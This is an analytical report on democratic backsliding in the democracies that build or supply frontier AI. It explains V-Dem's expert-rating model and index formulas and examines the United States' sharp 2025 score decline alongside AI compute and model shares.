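# Measured democratic erosion in the leading AI-developing democracies, 2016 to 2026

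## What democratic erosion means and which democracies build frontier AI

The United States builds most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its democracy score also fell more than any other country's in 2025, according to V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Political scientists call this kind of decline democratic erosion or democratic backsliding, which means a gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually by an elected government. A common argument for American leadership in AI relies on the United States being a democracy, so the measured decline and any doubts about the measurement are both relevant to that argument.

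### Erosion, coups and bad policy

Much of the later literature starts from a definition by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) defines backsliding as any state action that weakens or eliminates the institutions an existing democracy depends on, and divides it into six varieties. Classic coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, but coups whose leaders promise early elections and the slow manipulation of elections long before polling day had not. The sixth variety, executive aggrandizement, matters most for the United States.

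In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader removes the checks on their office one at a time, often by formally legal means. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In 2010 he won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Because each step was based on a vote or a statute, the government could present it as the will of the people.

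In a coup, by contrast, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally try to oust the sitting executive. In a self-coup, the elected leader stays but suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts both as backsliding. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, exclude both and reserve the term for threats that arise within the constitutional process. This report follows their narrower usage. It fits the view that erosion is incremental, which *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes as a key point of consensus among researchers.

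The word "gradual" barely fits the American case. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), other countries in the current wave of decline have typically needed about a decade to fall as far as the United States fell in one year. It still counts as erosion because an elected president expanded his power from inside the office, and nobody suspended the constitution.

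Telling erosion from bad policy is harder. Haggard and Kaufman ask whether a government is deliberately undermining free and fair elections, basic political rights and liberties, or the checks that other institutions place on the executive. A government can run up debts or lose a war without undermining any of these, as long as voters, courts and legislators can still stop or replace it. Tariffs show how close the two can be. Whether a tariff is wise is a question of policy, but when the Supreme Court ruled against President Donald Trump's tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different legal provision, and Nord and colleagues treat this as getting around the court. The example is weaker than they suggest, because governments that lose in court often try again under another law. Openly defying the ruling would have been a much clearer case of erosion.

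Researchers also disagree about what counts as democratic erosion. Some include a change in norms or rhetoric even if no institution changes, and others do not. They also differ on whether a failed attempt, such as an unsuccessful effort to overturn an election result (an example Baron and colleagues give), is evidence of erosion or evidence that the institutions held.

V-Dem uses the term autocratization for a substantial and sustained fall in a country's democracy score from any starting level. Its researchers record an episode only when small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the episode backsliding if it begins in a democracy and regression if it begins in an autocracy. If backsliding continues until the country is no longer a democracy, they call the result democratic breakdown. Most backsliding countries are still democracies when the label first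 applies to them, and the United States was still one at the end of 2025.

### Electoral and liberal democracy

The United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025, according to V-Dem's data. In an electoral democracy, voters choose their leaders in free, fair and recurring elections and have the freedoms of speech, media and association that make those elections meaningful. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, equal civil liberties, and a legislature and courts that can effectively check the executive.

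A country can stop being a liberal democracy and remain an electoral one. Nord and colleagues have classed Israel as an electoral democracy since 2023, the year Benjamin Netanyahu's government campaigned to curb the Supreme Court's power to review its decisions. Israel still had competitive elections, a critical press and very large street protests. The dispute was over whether anyone besides voters could block the government's decisions, so a score based only on elections would have missed most of it.

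Israel is part of a broader trend. The number of liberal democracies fell from a peak of 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Some of that rise comes from liberal democracies declining into electoral ones, so Nord and colleagues warn against reading it as good news.

These categories come from Regimes of the World, a typology that uses V-Dem's data. V-Dem's Steering Committee officially endorses only the project's main numerical indices, not this typology. A country near a boundary can change category when its score moves slightly, so the category is less informative than the score.

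### Which democracies count

A democracy counts here if it hosts developers at or near the frontier, holds a large amount of the computing power that AI needs ("compute"), or supplies something that frontier developers could not easily replace. The United States clearly meets the first two criteria. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), credits it with 50 of the notable AI models released in 2025, compared with 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. OpenAI alone released 19. The count uses a hand-picked list that favours models that advanced the state of the art or drew many citations, so it shows a general pattern but does not cover every model.

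The newest estimate of how AI compute is distributed comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. An update of October 27, 2026 used customs records to trace where AI chips had gone. It estimated that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips made there, and the remaining 18% in the rest of the world.

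Older figures of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China still circulate, for instance in a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). They match an Epoch AI estimate for May 2025, which measured a different quantity, the performance of large clusters of AI chips. China's share is less certain than the American share in every version. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises reading its own figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors had entered China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

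Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the same date. The American share is around 70% or more however it is counted, and most of it belongs to a few companies subject to US law.

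No other democracy comes near this, and the rest qualify on narrower grounds. Stanford HAI counted one notable model each from the United Kingdom, France and Canada in 2025. That count probably understates Britain's role, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which both develop general-purpose models some way behind the leaders.

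Taiwan qualifies as a supplier, and its position is the strongest of any country outside the United States. Stanford HAI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025. South Korea qualifies as both a developer and a supplier. Its five notable models are the third-highest national total, and it makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also accounts for 6% of world trade in AI-related goods, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported by The Asset. Japan's share of that trade is 3%, which understates its importance because Japanese firms dominate the supply of several specialised chemicals and machines that chipmaking requires.

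Germany's case for inclusion is similar. It plays a small role in building models. Stanford HAI counts only two notable models from Europe in 2025, one from Britain and one from France. But the German firm Zeiss makes the optics for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands would also pass the supplier test, because the Dutch firm ASML makes those machines. Another report could therefore reasonably choose a different set of countries from the ten selected here.

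Israel and India are the marginal cases. Israel is included because Nvidia, which bought the Israeli firm Mellanox in 2020, develops much of its networking equipment there. This hardware connects thousands of chips into one cluster. India has very many software engineers and a government that subsidises a national pool of AI chips, but it has no developer near the frontier. It is also the only country on the list whose status as a democracy is disputed.

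At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues classed Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and France as liberal democracies, though France was close enough to the boundary that it might belong in the category below. They classed the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel as electoral democracies, all close enough to the boundary that they might belong in the category above. They classed India as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections without enough of the freedoms that make elections fair. That classification would exclude India from a list of democracies, but raters disagree about India's status, and leaving it out would settle the question by definition.

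### The United States from 2016 to 2026

The American scores follow a sequence of events that readers outside the country may want in order.

- **November 2016:** Donald Trump, a Republican, wins the presidency. He takes office in January 2017.
- **December 2019:** The House of Representatives impeaches him for the first time. The Senate acquits him in February 2020.
- **November 2020:** Joe Biden, a Democrat, defeats Trump, who refuses to concede and tries to have the result overturned.
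- **January 6, 2021:** Trump's supporters storm the Capitol while Congress is counting the electoral votes. Congress finishes the count that night, and Biden takes office two weeks later.
- **November 2024:** Trump defeats Kamala Harris. His second term begins in January 2025.
- **November 3, 2026:** Midterm elections decide every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate.

January 6, 2021, is a test case for the dispute over how to score failed attempts. Congress certified the election result, so the institution survived, but for the first time in modern American history a defeated president had tried to stay in power. Raters who score institutions therefore have reason to treat that day differently from raters who score norms.

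V-Dem's experts assess the quality of elections only in years when a country holds them, so the American scores for 2025 still rest on the 2024 elections. In the University of Gothenburg's announcement of the 2026 report, *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*, Staffan Lindberg, who directed the V-Dem Institute until 2025, called the 2026 midterms a critical test. V-Dem releases new data each spring, so its assessment of the midterms should appear in 2027.

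### Who does the measuring

Four instruments supply most of the evidence. They differ in method and in who funds them, and the funding matters when critics ask whether the scores reflect the raters' own views.

V-Dem asks several thousand scholars and other experts detailed questions about countries they know, and combines the answers statistically. Five principal investigators from universities in Sweden, Norway and the United States form its highest decision-making body (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026, *Organization and Management*). Steven Wilson has directed the institute in Gothenburg since February 2026. The University of Gothenburg and the Swedish Research Council are among V-Dem's main funders. V-Dem publishes a dataset and an annual Democracy Report. The report reflects its authors' views, not an official position of the project, and its language about the United States is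 much stronger than the Steering Committee's.

Analysts at Freedom House, a non-profit in Washington, score each country's political rights and civil liberties out of 100 every year. US government grants long supplied most of its budget, until the foreign-aid cuts of 2025.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, compiles an annual index from five categories, including political culture and the functioning of government. The EIU makes its money by selling analysis.

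Bright Line Watch regularly surveys political scientists and the American public about how well American democracy is working. Political scientists at Dartmouth College, the University of Chicago and the University of Rochester run the group, with support from foundations and universities. Unlike the other three, it concentrates on a single country, so it provides little information about how the United States compares with the other nine countries.

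## How V-Dem turns expert answers into a democracy score

V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions about courts, elections, the media and other institutions, rather than rating American democracy as a whole. V-Dem combines their answers in stages. A statistical model first turns the ratings on each question into one score per country and year. V-Dem then groups related scores into sub-indices and uses fixed formulas to combine those into the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), which both run from 0 to 1. V-Dem's choices at each stage affect how large the American decline looks.

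### One question and the people who answer it

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) uses one of V-Dem's questions, "Is there freedom from political killings?", as its main example. The question covers only killings that the state or its agents commit without due process to eliminate political opponents. Experts choose a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, political killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them. At level 2, they happen occasionally, typically without top leaders' approval. At level 3, there are a few isolated cases, and at level 4 there are none. Experts cannot simply look up the answer, because many governments hide such killings.

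V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question, country and year. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest round averaged 5.1 experts per country for each survey, a set of questions on one theme such as the judiciary. About 85% of the experts are academics, and most of the others work in the media or public affairs. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a political party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank.

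The experts work separately and state how confident they are in each rating. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because some governments might punish them and partly because governments have reasons to influence the scores. But it publishes the individual ratings, so outsiders can study how the American raters behaved.

V-Dem also screens the ratings every year. An algorithm compares each expert's new answers with that person's earlier habits and with the answers of other experts on the same country. Staff then look at the most extreme cases. Over ten years, V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of about 5,000 experts.

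### From several ratings to one score

V-Dem combines the five ratings using a model that estimates and adjusts for two differences between experts that a simple average would ignore. Experts differ in how strict they are, so one person's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". They also differ in how often they make mistakes.

The model treats freedom from political killings as a point on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Call a country's true position z. Each expert perceives z with some random error, and the typical size of that error, σ, is larger for less reliable experts. Each expert also has personal cut-offs that divide the scale into the five levels. The probability that an expert chooses a given level is then:

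Φ[(upper cut-off − z) / σ] − Φ[(lower cut-off − z) / σ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed error falls below a given value. The top level has no upper cut-off and the bottom level has no lower one.

Suppose a country's true position is 1.6. A strict expert chooses level 4 only if they perceive the position as above 2.0, while a lenient expert chooses it if they perceive it as above 1.2. If σ, the standard deviation of an expert's error, is 0.5 for both, the strict expert chooses level 4 with a probability of 21% and the lenient expert with a probability of 79%. Averaging their ratings would treat this difference as disagreement about the country, although the experts differ only in where they draw the line. If σ is 2 for both, the probabilities become 42% and 58%. Ratings with errors this large contain little information about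 the country, so the model gives them less weight.

Such models belong to item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. An exam board can use pupils' right and wrong answers to estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. V-Dem similarly estimates countries' positions together with the experts' cut-offs and reliability. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about plausible values and updates them using the experts' ratings.

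Two of these starting assumptions matter for the results. The first is that the cut-offs of experts on the same country lie close to a national average, and that national averages lie close to a world average. Pemstein and colleagues chose how close after long experimentation, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The chosen closeness limits how much of a low rating the model can attribute to an expert's strictness.

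The other assumption is each country's starting position on the scale, which V-Dem sets at the average of the country's raw ratings, weighted by the experts' confidence. Statisticians often start every case at zero, the middle of the scale. In a test that did this, the Netherlands' score for political killings dropped in 2013 and 2014, although that was the only period in which every rater agreed that there were none. Starting from the raw average removed the error. But where the model has little information about how strict a country's experts are, the score stays near the raw average and the model doesn't correct for their strictness.

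Most experts rate only one country, so V-Dem has little information for comparing experts across countries. If every expert on a country were unusually strict, their ratings would look the same as those of fair experts on a less democratic country. V-Dem has two main ways of telling these situations apart. One uses bridge coders, who are experts that rate more than one country over a long period. Coppedge and colleagues give the number of bridge coders as 600 in one passage and 700 in another, and accept that this is too few to make countries fully comparable.

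V-Dem therefore also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. They contain no country names or dates, so an expert on any country can rate them. Because everyone who rates a vignette has read the same facts, differences in the ratings mostly come from how strict each expert is. Answering is voluntary, but the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%.

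Strictness matters less in comparisons between two years in the same country. An expert who was equally strict about the United States in 2024 and 2025 can still record the change between them correctly. A change in strictness is a more serious problem. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who are members of the V-Dem project, defend it in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They accept that the model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years. They doubt this has happened, though critics of expert coding suspect it has.

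The model also allows sudden changes. V-Dem tried making each year's score depend on the previous year's, but dropped the idea because it blurred abrupt events. Germany's scores for political killings during the Holocaust came out too high, even though every rater had chosen the lowest level, because its good post-war scores pulled the earlier ones up. Without that dependence, a sharp one-year fall in the ratings for the United States appears almost in full in the country's score.

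### What the credible intervals mean

For each score, the model produces a large set of plausible values, 1,800 for a single indicator. V-Dem publishes the median as its best estimate, along with a 68% credible interval, the narrowest range that contains 68% of the plausible values. For the United States in 2025, V-Dem gives an LDI of 0.57 with an interval from 0.51 to 0.62, and an EDI of 0.74 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.79. If the model is right, the true value has roughly a one in three chance of lying outside such an interval.

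A 95% interval, the kind many readers are used to, would be about twice as wide. For the American LDI it would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.68, well below the 2024 score of 0.75. But the 2024 score is uncertain too. If its error were as large as the 2025 error and independent of it, the fall of 0.18 would be about 2.3 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a real change. The same rough calculation for the EDI gives only 1.4. Both calculations are probably too cautious, because many of the same experts rated both years and their errors partly cancel out. Even so, V-Dem's evidence for a fall is stronger for liberal democracy than for electoral democracy.

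To avoid making the intervals too narrow, V-Dem counts any stretch of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single observation. Several northern European countries, for example, have had top marks on some questions since the Second World War, and counting each year separately would make their experts look far more reliable than the evidence justifies.

The intervals widen when experts disagree or when few of them have rated a case. They do not account for an error that all the experts share or for the possibility that a different formula would have been better.

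### From indicators to the two indices

The score for political killings goes into a sub-index called equality before the law and individual liberty. V-Dem builds this sub-index using factor analysis, which extracts what a group of related indicators have in common, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. It then averages this sub-index with two others, judicial constraints and legislative constraints on the executive, to get the Liberal Component Index (LCI).

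V-Dem uses a plain average for the LCI because it regards the three parts as substitutes, so strong courts can make up for a weak legislature. A fall in any one part therefore lowers the LCI by a third as much. If legislative constraints fell by 0.30 and the other two parts held steady, the LCI would fall by 0.10.

Executive oversight, one of the American indicators that fell most in 2025, measures whether bodies other than the legislature hold the executive to account. Yet V-Dem (2026) lists it as one of the four indicators that make up legislative constraints, so a fall in that sub-index can partly reflect weaker oversight by bodies outside Congress.

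The EDI has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression together with alternative sources of information. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is their product. In the weighted average, elected officials and suffrage each count for an eighth and the other three for a quarter each, because a country can score well on those two through its formal rules alone.

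Coppedge and colleagues combine multiplication and averaging because they see merit in both. Multiplication reflects the view that every part is necessary, since a universal right to vote is worth little if the count is fraudulent. Averaging lets one freedom partly make up for the lack of another. Their example is Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections but people could organise, strike and read a free press. It was still more democratic than Italy under Mussolini, where those freedoms were missing as well.

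Half of the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) comes from multiplying its five components together, which lowers the score of a country with several moderate weaknesses. If all five components were 0.8, their average would be 0.8 but their product would be 0.33, and the EDI would be 0.56.

V-Dem builds the LDI from the EDI and the LCI in much the same way:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × LCI + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × LCI

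V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect LCI of 1 would receive an LDI of exactly 0.5. This requires 0.5 raised to the exponent to equal one third. The exponent reduces the contribution of the electoral part whenever the EDI is below 1, so good courts cannot raise the LDI of a country with poor elections very far.

The last term has half the weight, and because it multiplies the two parts, a low score on either one reduces how much the other adds. A country with perfect elections and no checks on its executive would have an LDI of 0.25, whereas a simple average of the EDI and the LCI would give it 0.5. A rise of 0.10 in the LCI adds about 0.06 to the LDI when the EDI is 0.84, but only about 0.04 when the EDI is 0.5.

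Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at this formula tentatively. They give the added and multiplied terms equal weight in the EDI because they have no strong reason to prefer either. They also tested several alternative EDI formulas, and the results correlated with the official index at 0.94 or higher. Correlations this high mean that countries end up in a similar order under each formula, but the size of a fall in one country's score may still differ between formulas.

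### The American scores worked through

According to V-Dem, the American EDI fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, and the LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Solving the formula for the LCI with these scores gives about 0.89 for 2024 and about 0.74 for 2025. These results are approximate because the published scores are rounded and V-Dem applies the formula to hundreds of plausible values before taking the median.

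The formula can also show what would have happened if only one of the two parts had changed.

| Case | EDI | LCI (implied) | LDI | Fall from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Only the EDI falls | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Only the LCI falls | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The two parts account for about equal shares of the decline, even though the LCI fell by 0.15 and the EDI by only 0.10, because the LDI is more sensitive to the EDI at these levels. The separate effects add up to 0.19, slightly more than the actual fall, because when two indices are multiplied, a fall in one slightly reduces the effect of a fall in the other.

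The EDI covers freedom of expression as well as elections, so it would be wrong to attribute half of the decline to elections. V-Dem reports that the largest US declines were in expression and the media, constraints on the executive, and the rule of law and individual liberties. Indicators of association, suffrage and the conduct of elections changed much less or not at all. If only the EDI's expression component had changed, it would have had to fall by at least 0.16 to lower the index by 0.10.

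The choice of formula considerably affects the size of the decline. A simple average of the EDI and the LCI would have fallen by about 0.13, from about 0.87 to 0.74. Multiplying the two would have produced a drop of about 0.20. V-Dem's formula gives a drop of 0.18, close to the upper end of that range. All three formulas show a large decline, but a reader who thinks that strong elections can compensate for weak checks on the president has reason to prefer a smaller figure.

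### Old elections and revised scores

V-Dem carries election scores forward between elections, so the American EDI for 2025 combines new ratings of free expression with earlier ratings of election problems such as fraud and campaign violence. V-Dem's Steering Committee points out that this limits how far the index could fall in a single year.

Because the American election scores in the 2025 data are carried forward rather than based on an election held that year, their stability is not evidence that elections would have been just as clean under the conditions of 2025. Expert ratings of the November 2026 midterms will provide new evidence. The election scores will hold up if experts find that the midterms went well, but if they find problems, the EDI could drop suddenly, even if the causes built up over two years.

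Past scores also change. Nord and colleagues explain that V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset, back to 1789, every year. Experts join and leave, and each new rating can alter the model's estimate of how strict or reliable an expert is, which affects the scores for earlier years. Experts who joined from 2020 onwards also rate their country in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they judge recent events against a longer history. V-Dem sometimes changes the model too. For version 16, the 2026 release, it altered the starting assumption about the world-average cut-offs. Pemstein and colleagues found that this left the country scores roughly the same.

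For these reasons, V-Dem warns in *Download the data* (2026) that comparisons between versions can mislead. The difference between the 2025 score in the newest release and the 2024 score in the previous one mixes real change with revision. The American figures of 0.75 and 0.57 both come from version 16, so they avoid this problem.

### Regime categories and episodes of autocratization

The Regimes of the World typology classifies countries as liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies or closed autocracies. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.

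Coppedge and colleagues write that countries with an EDI above 0.5 tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. The United States is far above that level, with even the lower end of its 68% interval at 0.69. It is no longer classified as a liberal democracy because of that category's further requirements, such as effective checks on the executive.

Uncertainty about countries near the line between democracy and autocracy also affects the worldwide count of democracies. Nord and colleagues' best estimate for the end of 2025 is 87, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95, depending on how those countries are classified.

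V-Dem's researchers use separate rules to identify episodes of autocratization. They count a yearly decline towards the 0.1 threshold only if the EDI falls by more than 0.01. Once a country passes the threshold, they date the start of the episode to the year the decline began in earnest. They treat smaller movements as fluctuations that could be measurement error.

As a result, a country may join the list of autocratizing countries years after its decline began, which raises the count for past years. Nord and colleagues revised their 2021 figure upwards in this way, to a record 50 countries. Their 2025 total of 44 includes ten countries identified for the first time. Eleven episodes that the previous year's report described as ongoing now count as finished.

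The rules use the EDI, even though the Democracy Report mostly presents the LDI, so a government could substantially weaken the courts and the legislature without starting an episode, as long as elections, association and expression held up. Nord and colleagues list the United States as a new autocratizer in 2025. On the rounded figures, its EDI fell that year by 0.10, which is exactly the threshold. The published scores do not show whether the 2025 decline was enough on its own or whether small declines in earlier years also counted.

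## What V-Dem recorded in the United States

V-Dem recorded a fall in American democracy around the start of Donald Trump's first term, a partial recovery under Joe Biden, and a much larger fall after Trump returned. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* lists the yearly scores on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). The last column below gives the change from the previous year.

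| Year | LDI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.85 | – |
| 2016 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| 2017 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 2018 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 2019 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| 2022 | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | +0.02 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | −0.18 |

The American score fell by 0.10 during Trump's first term, from 0.83 to 0.73, with most of the fall in 2017. Nord and colleagues write that it fell from 0.85 in those four years, but 0.85 is the score for 2015. V-Dem's scores describe a country as it stood on December 31, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.83 came in 2016, while Barack Obama was still in office. The storming of the Capitol on January 6, 2021, counts toward the score for 2021, which otherwise covers Biden's first year and was 0.03 higher than the score for 2020.

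By 2023 the score had regained 0.06, half of what it had lost since 2015. It then fell by 0.04 in 2024, and Nord and colleagues date the current episode of autocratization from that year, although Biden was president throughout. They think the election campaign is a likely cause. Trump threatened to cancel the licences of broadcasters whose coverage he considered unfair, and Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. The LDI can reasonably count these acts even though neither man was in government, because it measures the state of a country's institutions whoever weakens them. But the 2024 fall came before Trump's second administration and should not be counted as part of its record.

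### How unusual the 2025 fall was

The United States dropped from 20th to 51st among the 179 countries that V-Dem ranks. It now stands between Slovakia and Greece, and all three scores round to 0.57. The best estimates for the countries ranked 42nd to 63rd all lie inside the American 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62, so the true American rank could easily be ten places higher or lower.

V-Dem's Steering Committee compared the fall of 0.18 with every one-year change in the dataset since 1789. Of 25,464 observations, 36, or 0.14%, showed a larger drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. Nord and colleagues count six larger drops since 2000. Five coincided with military coups in Burkina Faso, Fiji, Myanmar and Thailand (twice), and the sixth with President Kais Saied's self-coup in Tunisia.

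The 0.14% figure makes the American fall look somewhat rarer than it was, because a country with a very low score cannot fall by 0.18. More than a third of the countries in the 2025 ranking scored 0.18 or less. The list since 2000 is better evidence of how rare the fall was. In each of those cases soldiers or a president openly broke with the constitutional order, whereas the American constitution stayed in force throughout 2025.

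The fall on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) was less unusual. It was the largest of the year, at 0.10, but Georgia's score fell by 0.08 in the same period, and 163 earlier observations had a bigger drop.

The United States had counted as a liberal democracy for more than 50 years before it lost that status in 2025. Its reclassification is the main reason the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in one year.

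### Congress and the oversight bodies

V-Dem's experts give ratings without reasons, so nobody can tell from the scores which events affected the ratings. Nord and colleagues offer their own account of those events. Some of their examples, such as Trump's response to the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026, came after the period the scores cover, which ended on December 31, 2025.

The score for legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over 100 years. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one third, though it is about 29%. The drop accounts for slightly more than half of the year's decline in the Liberal Component Index (LCI).

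Two indicators account for much of the drop. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The rating for executive oversight, which covers bodies other than the legislature, fell from 3.2 to 1.4 over the same period. Nord and colleagues present both declines as failures of Congress, but the second, larger one is mainly evidence about watchdogs elsewhere in the government.

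The main charge against Congress concerns its constitutional control over federal spending. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's ability to withhold funds that Congress has approved. According to Nord and colleagues, the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected such funds on its own. In early 2025, it ended over 90% of the contracts of USAID, the American foreign-aid agency. Nord and colleagues add that the Supreme Court helped widen the president's control over spending, which gives the administration some legal cover.

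Nord and colleagues also contrast the 225 executive orders Trump signed in 2025 with the 49 laws Congress passed, almost all on minor matters. The comparison is a weak measure of power because an amendment to tax deadlines after natural disasters counts the same as the huge tax and spending act Trump signed that July. But it fits a wider pattern in which the Senate confirmed nominees whom critics considered unqualified and Congress let the president close or shrink agencies it had created.

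V-Dem rates whether a check works in practice, not why it fails. Its rating of Congress therefore does not adjust for the fact that Republicans held both chambers and chose to support a president of their own party, as voters might expect. Party loyalty also does not explain the whole fall in the score for legislative constraints. The score was higher in the first two years of Trump's first term, when Republicans also controlled both chambers.

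Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that Trump dismissed 17 of them in January 2025, citing "changing priorities". A White House statement called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025). The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a rationale. The Justice Department argued in court that the president may remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice requirement and the removal power are in separate sentences of the law, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight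 officials who had sued.

In June 2026 the administration won a much bigger case about the power to dismiss officials, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). It probably also ends protection against such firings for members of similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

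Conservatives defend the result on constitutional grounds. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the Court's view that any president may remove people who exercise executive authority. The argument is that executive branch officials should answer to the one person voters elect to run it. Nord and colleagues had called the unitary executive theory, which underlies this position, a fringe doctrine. That description no longer fits after the ruling, at least for the power to dismiss commissioners.

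The ruling weakens the claim that such dismissals were illegal. It does not weaken V-Dem's rating in the same way, because a watchdog whom the president can fire at will is a weaker check even if the firing is lawful. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Trump describing the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power". His critics agree that it does, but they disagree with him about whether that is good for democracy. The LDI reflects the critics' view by design, since it counts checks on the executive as part of what it measures.

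### Courts and law firms

Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84, though 0.84 is the lowest score since 1900. Three of the five indicators declined substantially: the government's compliance with the Supreme Court, its compliance with other courts, and the Supreme Court's independence.

Nord and colleagues cite the administration's refusal to follow some court orders and its misconduct complaints against judges who had ruled against it. They also cite Trump's pardons for about 1,500 people over the Capitol attack, and a senior aide's remark that judges were staging an "insurrection". They are wrong to say that the administration filed resolutions to impeach judges, because only members of the House can do that.

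Trump's executive orders against law firms are a stronger example. They penalised firms that had represented his political opponents, which could make other lawyers reluctant to take cases against the government. Four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the firms' freedom of speech and other constitutional protections. The Justice Department has continued to defend the orders on appeal.

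These rulings also help explain why the judicial score fell so little. In Connecticut Public's *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds* (2026), John Carey, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, says he thinks American ratings might have dropped further if courts had not resisted. The Supreme Court's record is mixed. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out that the Court paused many lower-court orders against Trump's policies and barred those courts from issuing nationwide injunctions, before ruling against him on tariffs.

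### Civil rights and equality before the law

The score for civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.82 in 2025, roughly its level in the late 1960s. Many of the changes Nord and colleagues describe here concern anti-discrimination policy. Trump revoked a 1965 order that required federal contractors to prevent discrimination, and banned them from running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division turned to investigating voter fraud and "anti-white" discrimination, and about 70% of its lawyers left.

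The administration holds that DEI programmes are themselves a form of racial discrimination, so ending them protects civil rights. Many Americans disagree, but this part of the dispute has little direct connection with the score. The indicators that fell cover political killings, torture, religious freedom, access to justice, predictable law enforcement and impartial administration, and none of them measures diversity programmes.

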